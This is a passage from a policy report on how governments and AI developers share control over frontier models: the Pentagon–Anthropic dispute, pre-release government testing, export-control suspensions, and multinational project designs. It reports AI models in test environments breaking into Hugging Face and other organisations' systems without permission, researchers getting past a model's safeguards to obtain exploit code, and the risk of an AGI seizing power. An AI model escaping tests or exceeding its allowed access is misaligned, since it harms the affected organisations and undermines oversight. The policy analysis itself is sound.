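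I find the Pentagon's argument convincing about military operations but weak as a defence of what it did to Anthropic. Elected leaders should decide whether to attack a target, but it doesn't follow that every company must supply the means. Thayer's worry about reliability justifies switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll, which Hegseth's announcement would have done.

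The September ruling strengthens the government's position in future negotiations. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the 2018 law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that insists on such restrictions risks losing both the Pentagon and its contractors as customers.

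### The comparison with defence contractors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers defence contractors as a model of close state control without state ownership. Lockheed Martin has private shareholders, but the US government specifies much of what it makes, inspects its work, audits its costs and clears its staff. The government also licenses the company's foreign sales, so it can block the sale of a fighter to a hostile state.

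Defence contracts also settle some residual control rights in advance. Many contain a changes clause, which lets a government official alter the specification within the general scope of the contract. The contractor must keep working while the two sides argue about the price. The government can usually end the contract whenever it likes, if it pays for the work done. Contracts for commercial products normally require both sides to agree to any change. AI companies have mostly sold their models to the government as commercial products, with their own terms attached.

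AI developers differ from defense contractors first in how much they depend on government money. Lockheed Martin gets roughly three quarters of its sales from the US government. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, about 400 times the value of the whole agreement. A developer with that much private money can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

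Large civilian sales make a developer less dependent on the military budget, but the government can still hurt it by putting pressure on buyers who have nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the February announcements. The company told the court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related Pentagon work, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.

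An AI model is also a different kind of product from a fighter jet. The military pays to develop a fighter, writes its specification and is often the only lawful buyer at home. Private investors paid for Claude, and hospitals and programmers use the same model, so a change made for the Pentagon could affect other users unless Anthropic trains a separate version. A model might also refuse an order because of how it was trained, which a missile cannot do. The Pentagon can test a model before using it, but tests cannot cover every request soldiers might make in a war.

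A state with several good suppliers can ignore one company's refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that the Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and other agencies were soon discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. If only one company had a superintelligence, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors and would have had a much stronger reason to invoke the Defense Production Act.

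### Joint control or bargaining

Before their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon shared some decisions. Anthropic chose what to train, the Pentagon chose its operations, and a contract both had accepted limited how the model could be used. Formally, neither could change those limits alone.

That falls short of joint control, because the arrangement had no agreed way to resolve a disagreement about the limits themselves. Hegseth wanted different terms, Amodei would not accept them, and each then used whatever power he had outside the contract. Six months of litigation produced two rulings with different outcomes, and neither settled who should decide the military uses of an AI. I would call this bargaining, because each side's share of control depended on how badly it needed the other at the time. A better rival model or a new war could have changed that share.

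A contract could turn the bargain into joint control by fixing the permitted uses for its whole term and naming a judge or arbitrator with security clearance to rule on doubtful cases within hours. It could also require the company to keep supplying the current model for a set period after either side withdraws. Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed urgent exceptions on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in the chain of command.

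## Government's part in testing and releasing models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over models that Anthropic had already delivered, but a government can also intervene around the time of a model's release. In June 2026 the US government, which owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, took an Anthropic model off the market three days after its launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new one.

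### From the end of training to release

The developer's staff can start using a model as soon as training produces a working version. Over the following weeks, they test it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful exchanges. Outside testers may get access during this period. The developer may then offer the model to a few trusted partners before releasing it to the public.

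At each stage, the US government can make requests that the developer is free to refuse. It has fewer legal powers, and most of those in the table depend on a disputed reading of export law.

| Stage | With the developer's agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Test and advise | Restrict access for foreign staff, if export law applies |
| Tests before release | Examine the model without its safeguards and suggest changes | No general power to demand the model, emergency powers aside |
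| Preview for trusted partners | Help choose the partners | Require a licence for foreign users, if export law applies |
| General release | Obtain a delay | The same licence requirement |
| After release | Test again and share reports of misuse | The same requirement, which can force the model off the market |

### What government testers get

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

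Under the new agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a model with safeguards declines to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it is unable to write one or has learned to refuse. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

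The tests focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary, so a developer can release a model even if CAISI reports a bad result.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models by agreement. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market.

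President Trump tried to make early access routine with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Officials would develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could let officials help choose those partners.

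The public could wait much longer than 30 days for a model, because that period comes before the partner stage and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form, but notes that it brings the administration directly into pre-release evaluation for the first time and creates substantial institutions for that work.

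### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump disclaimed compulsory licences for releases, his commerce secretary imposed a licence requirement on two models under a different law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

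Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. American customers lost access too, even though the order formally concerned exports.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the code demonstrating the exploit.

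The company ran these tests in its own defence, but they were specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that recalling models on those grounds would prevent nearly all new launches, because nobody can yet make safeguards that resist every trick. It also complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

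Officials did have reasons to be nervous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. The company also expected that someone would eventually find a way around the safeguards that unlocked a wide range of those abilities. An official who hears of a bypass three days after launch cannot know at once whether it is that serious. A halt of a few days to find out is easier to defend than one of 18 days.

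Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department both runs the voluntary tests and issues the orders, so a developer that gives CAISI a model to test may be supplying evidence for an order against itself. It may face an order even if the model does well, since the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

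### Whether a chat is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its goods reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used the second provision to restrict foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

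The larger doubt is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and that bill would be unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

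The government's best reply may be that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this reply is weak. The export rules restrict showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that people can read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make showing someone a compiled program an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make letting someone chat with a model an export either.

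Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he wrote to Anthropic on 30 June to say a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Ending the licence requirement gave Anthropic what it wanted but also removed most of what Legion LegalTech had asked the court to stop.

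In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside computing power for government research.

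Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would help most when the developer and the government agree on the scores. If they disagree, someone still has to make the final decision, and Anthropic wants a statute to settle who does. It says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts".

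### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identified them as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, the US government had not previously asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

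OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed the request on 26 June but did not name the offices. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners, and that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the order Anthropic had to obey. Officials were asking for a version of the voluntary framework from Trump's executive order while that framework was still being developed. According to one source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

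OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic, whatever officials told it. A company can legally refuse a request, but it will hesitate to refuse a department that has just disabled a competitor's best product. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order, so the company might have agreed to a limited launch anyway.

OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the delay. The company judged that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was below the highest level of cyber danger in those rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. According to Axios's source, the administration intervened because it considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos.

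OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, whose technical abilities he called impressive. If the changes were substantial, the government influenced the product as well as its release date.

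OpenAI had argued in June that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it also keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Despite the legal difference between their cases, OpenAI and Anthropic each kept a model from the public for about two weeks, gave selected partners access on 26 June, and made changes in consultation with the government before general release.

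### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord covers the frontier models that companies train now. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

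*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. A second internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate check. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and oversees the fixes.

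The government has no role in any of these layers, and none of them requires a model to pass an audit before release. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories left open turning it into law later. Amodei signed it for Anthropic, but he has asked Congress to give the government power to halt development, so he evidently does not think self-policing is enough.

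Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

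The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The deadline is about 1 February 2027, counted from the announcement. It will also review how companies report AI incidents and how agencies could respond with their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). None of these tasks involves approving or blocking a model. In an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he will be wary of recommending long delays.

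### Use inside the company before release

A rule about release doesn't apply while a developer keeps a model to itself, which may be for months. During that time, the model could help build its successor before any outsider has tested either. Trump's executive order lets developers request an assessment of a model still under development. But the 30 days of government access are counted back from a planned release to partners, so they have no start date if the developer plans no release.

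Models can also cause harm from inside a company's test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. The accord's first layer covers training as well as public use, so it addresses this problem, but only as a voluntary commitment.

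The Fable 5 order did restrict use of the models inside Anthropic, but only by foreign employees. Their American colleagues could legally have kept using the models to develop the next one. Export law restricts access by nationality because its purpose is to keep technology from foreign powers. A rule designed for internal use would instead depend on what the model is doing, such as whether it can change its own training code or run for days without supervision.

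Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggested in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that states could offer developers resources in exchange for oversight of how they use their models internally. Such a trade is most promising when the state offers something money can't buy, such as staff vetting or warnings of a planned theft. In return, the developer might let outside testers examine a new model before giving it access to the company's research systems, and report when it grants that access.

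The agreement would be hard to enforce. If the developer broke it, the state could withdraw its help, but withdrawing protection against foreign spies would make a dangerous model easier to steal. Computing power or electricity would be a better bargaining tool, because cutting it off would slow the developer without exposing the model's weights. This threat would have little effect on a developer with enough computing power or electricity of its own.

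In September 2026, Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company asked for anything in return. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow a model over time, whereas CAISI's testers usually receive one shortly before launch. The evaluator could see how staff use a model for research and whether they ignore warning signs when a deadline is close.

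The evaluators' independence would depend on details such as who pays them, whom they may tell about a problem, and whether the company can dismiss them. Even fully independent evaluators only observe, so for the state to share control, they would have to report to an official who could order the company to stop.

### How much control a say over release gives

The US government affected two of the six decisions in June 2026. It influenced when the companies released their models and helped decide who could use them during the previews. It also shut down a running service but didn't stop any training. The companies still chose what to train and how to guard the weights. The delays must have cost them revenue, but the government gained no claim on what they did earn.

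A government that can veto a release shares control, as this report uses the term. The US government's power in June was less secure than a veto, because in OpenAI's case it depended on the company's consent, and in Anthropic's on a reading of export law that a court might well have rejected. A statute that let officials block unsafe releases, with deadlines and a right of appeal, would make that power more secure.

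A power to veto releases would give the government a substantial share of control over models that developers sell as services, because most of the use and nearly all of the revenue come after release. It would give the government a much smaller share of control over superintelligence, because by the time a company had anything to submit for approval, it might be too late for anyone to refuse. The veto would amount to joint control of superintelligence only if the law treated the first serious use inside the company as a release.

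## Projects shared by several states and companies

The US government forced Fable 5 off the market worldwide in June 2026, and no other government had a part in the decision. Three published designs would give foreign governments a share in the project that builds the AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a company that sells shares to investors worldwide and obeys the rules of its host country. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a treaty organisation that would hire companies to build AGI and then superintelligence.

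| | Open company | Allied partnership | Treaty project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | Private investors, and state funds that choose to buy shares | Allied governments and companies | Member states, plus companies and individuals who buy equity |
| Who votes | Shareholders, by class of share | Probably nobody: the US government decides after consulting the others | Member states, in proportion to equity |
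| Who hosts it | One country, probably the United States, with some data centres abroad | The United States | The United States has half the computing, other founding countries the rest |
| Who gets access | Customers, unless the host restricts sales | The United States first, then allies and partner companies | Members, and other countries that stop training frontier models |

### An open company

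Bostrom thinks the present industry already roughly approximates his ideal design. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic. In his fullest example, the United States backs a single listed company, which he calls AGI Corp. The government could subsidise it, obstruct its competitors and let it buy them up despite competition law. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. Several would limit each other's power, but a lone leader could pause for safety without being overtaken.

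AGI Corp might have three classes of share, A, B and C, with the same claim on profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share respectively. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. The company could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to its founders. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and does not say how many shares each class would have.

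| Class | Shares | Share of profit | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 31.1% |
| B | 99,000 | 9.9% | 990,000 | 34.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 34.6% |

Bostrom also suggests a limit, perhaps 20 percent, on how much of the company any one country may own. The limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares, because a country that bought every Class C share would cast more than a third of the votes while owning only a thousandth of the company. A country that reached the limit by buying 200,000 Class A shares would have only 6.9 percent of the votes.

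The host government would have more power than any shareholder. It could forbid a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate AGI Corp's products in their own markets, and lobby the host. In a later version of the paper, Bostrom adds that a golden share held by a government could amount to soft nationalization, which would take the company further from his ideal.

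Current American law would also be an obstacle. The government reviews foreign investment on security grounds, and it can block a purchase or restrict a foreign owner's voting rights and access to information. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries under sanctions might need special waivers. It is therefore hard to imagine a Chinese state fund owning 20 percent of AGI Corp without an act of Congress or a very sympathetic president.

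### What the inequality figures measure

Shares cost money, so an open company gives most of its votes to the rich. Bostrom answers that a project run by one state would be even more unequal. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. World wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. Bostrom estimates a higher figure for world stock ownership, 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares but about 35 percent of all wealth. Bostrom calculates a coefficient of 0.96 for a US-only project.

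That calculation gives every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. The formula is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the Lorenz curve. The curve shows how much of the total belongs to the poorest 10 percent of people, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then climbs in a straight line to 100 percent. The area beneath it is a triangle:

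B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

When some people have equal stakes and the rest have none, G equals the fraction of people with none. The 0.96 would therefore be the same for any project that gave equal stakes to all Americans and nothing to anyone else, because Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. A project that did this for a group of countries with 9 percent of the world's population would score 0.91, the same as the open company. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's treaty project have roughly that share.

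The coefficient also measures the distribution of money better than the distribution of control. Control by vote depends more on how small a group can outvote everyone else. If Americans had equal votes in a national project, a majority of them would be about 2.1 percent of humanity. The richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its shares, so around 1 percent of humanity could form a majority in an open company with one vote per share. By this measure, control of the open company is more concentrated than control of the national project, even if no shares carry 1,000 votes.

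Neither calculation would closely match real power. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died, so equal influence for every American is a generous assumption. The open company's owners would live in many countries and seldom vote as a bloc, but many would leave their votes to fund managers. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

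Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Taxes would spread the money further, since the host country would tax AGI Corp's profits and other countries would tax their residents' dividends.

When Bostrom published the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the model would legitimize giving founders and early investors enormous wealth, or extra influence over the future, for work that the reader thought had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments could tax them, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. He would rule out rates near 100 percent, because they would take away the investors' property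 rights on which the model depends.

### Two vetoes

Another LessWrong reader thought the model amounted to letting companies do as they liked, and asked what would happen if a company used its AGI to take over the world, or if an AGI tried to do so on its own. Bostrom replied that an AI acting on its own is a problem for every model of governance. He said his model at least has two checks, since the company can decide not to build or release a system it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid one that fails its standards. A state-run project has only one such check. He said the host government could watch a company closely to stop it from seizing power, and added that a government laboratory might also try to seize power.

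Giving both the company and the government a veto helps guard against recklessness. If the company seeks power, however, the only check is the government's veto, which works only if officials learn of the plan in time. AGI Corp could in turn refuse to help a president who wanted to turn the AI on his opponents. Neither veto helps if the company and the government act together, and the foreign shareholders who would have the most reason to object have no veto.

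The company and the government may have to work closely together. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI improved fast. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. Executives might meet a government task force regularly, or officials might work inside the company. Such contact would make it easier for officials to notice a dangerous plan or to join one.

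Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He expects governance to need fundamental changes after that, and hopes people will then see more clearly what is required, perhaps with advice from the AI.

### An allied partnership on the F-35 model

Private investors would fund Bostrom's company. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected frontier computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and thought governments should share the cost with companies. His proposed partners would include Britain and other European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could contribute money, researchers, electricity and vital parts of the chip industry. The need for public money has been less obvious since Anthropic's stock-market offering.

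People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield finds this comparison misleading, because CERN's research has little military value and geopolitical rivals can take part in it. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that work, with subcontractors in several partner countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. The partners are divided into three tiers by how much they contribute, and their tier affects which technology they receive, which subcontracts their firms can bid for and when they get their aircraft. The United States has first access.

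The F-35 programme is not an encouraging model on cost, and Belfield himself calls it notorious for overruns. He puts its initial research and development at $400 billion, although that is closer to published estimates for developing and buying the whole American fleet.

He divides the growth of an AI partnership into five phases:

1. The governments agree on the structure, funding, companies and site of a pilot project, and promise to buy chips for it.
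2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with careful risk assessment throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners pay for a larger cluster with the next generation of chips, and then decide again every year or two.
4. Private and national projects join, until the partnership carries out most or even all of the largest training runs.
5. The partnership negotiates with adversaries, who might receive information or inspect its sites but would not become members.

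The partnership would have to order chips well in advance, because other customers have usually reserved the current generation by the time governments finish negotiating. A promise to buy the next generation would guarantee chipmakers a customer and the partnership a place in the queue.

In the fourth phase, control over chips would also take the place of a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. When the partnership moved on to the next generation, it could sell or transfer the old chips to licensed organisations in the member countries. A company could still train its own models, but always on older hardware. The states would thus influence what gets trained without approving individual training runs.

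Once the model is trained, users in member countries could access it over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed organisation in each country. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

### The seven rankings

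Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties.

| Property | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
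| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are his own judgement, and he offers them as a contribution to the debate without claiming to settle it. If a first place scores 1 point, a second 2 and a third 3, the allied project has the best (lowest) total, with 10 points against 16 for each of the others. These totals mean little, because they count avoiding a race and avoiding conflict separately, although the two are closely related and the allied project ranks first on both. They also give feasibility the same weight as each of the other six properties, although a project that never starts cannot be safe or legitimate.

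The allied project ranks first on safety and misuse partly because it has several decision-makers. Yet Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, because voting might lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. The allies could object and, if that failed, leave. The Netherlands could make a serious threat to leave because ASML, which is based there, makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also supply essential parts of the chip industry, but they rely on American military protection and would hesitate to leave.

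The United States has excluded partners from shared military projects before. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. As Bostrom recounts, Congress cut off the allies anyway with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a paying partner, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system.

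More partners also mean more places from which secrets can leak. Belfield proposes keeping the clusters in the United States, protected by American security services, and notes that the US government already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies. Of the two Los Alamos spies mentioned earlier, Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen but Theodore Hall was American, so a purely American project would have kept out only one of them. The risk of leaks may be greater after training, if the partnership sends the weights to organisations in a dozen countries.

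### How Comsat voted for the United States

MacAskill wanted the allies to have votes, not just a right to be consulted, and took his model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar describe it in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private company, with half its shares reserved for telecommunications carriers and half for the general public. Six of its 15 directors represented the carriers, six represented the public shareholders, and the president appointed the other three. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that established Intelsat.

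Comsat represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee and also managed the satellite system. The US government therefore acted through a company in which it held no shares, and it had appointed only a fifth of the board. But the 1962 law also let the president supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments. Comsat's two roles gave it a conflict of interest, since it helped decide on contracts that it would then manage.

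Members' votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because it included calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat and could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are inconsistent. Members that joined later could receive at most 17 percent of the votes in total, and the founders' votes shrank in proportion, so the American share could have dropped to 83 percent of 60.1 percent, or 49.9 percent. Histories of Intelsat usually give the starting share as 61 percent, which makes the minimum 50.6 percent.

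The United States had a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee was still divided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

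Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. Negotiations for permanent agreements began that year, and the resulting terms took effect in 1973. These terms limited the American vote to 40 percent and removed Comsat as manager after a transition. The United States had expected its technological lead to shrink and had accepted a weaker position later in return for a quick start. The United States might refuse the same exchange over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

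Even Intelsat's quick start took two years, from the 1962 law to the interim agreements. Bostrom objects that a treaty is slow to negotiate and relies on untested institutions, whereas company law already exists. But he says other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits would go to its host country, while members of a treaty organisation could more easily negotiate to keep their full share.

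### MacAskill's treaty

The treaty project MacAskill proposes would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. He adds the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea because they are important to the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its leading position in chipmaking, in the hope that China would then be more willing to join later.

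The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix would give companies and individuals a share of the profit but no votes.

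Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. In the main text, major decisions would also need the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine), but the draft treaty omits this condition.

The omission would matter because voting shares count for more when other shares carry no votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. The same would be true on the first day, before any of the 23 percent was sold, unless the treaty counted unsold shares. The United States could then make every major decision alone under the draft treaty, while the main text would still require it to persuade five other founders.

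The organisation would own the models and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model outside the project unless the organisation gave permission and could inspect the work. The companies would be contractors, as defined earlier, and would have no vote even if they bought equity.

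Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that using the weights would require six of the nine founders. Stolen files would then be useless to a thief who had penetrated only one or two governments. A thief could still attack a data centre while the model was running there, and data centres in several countries would need guarding.

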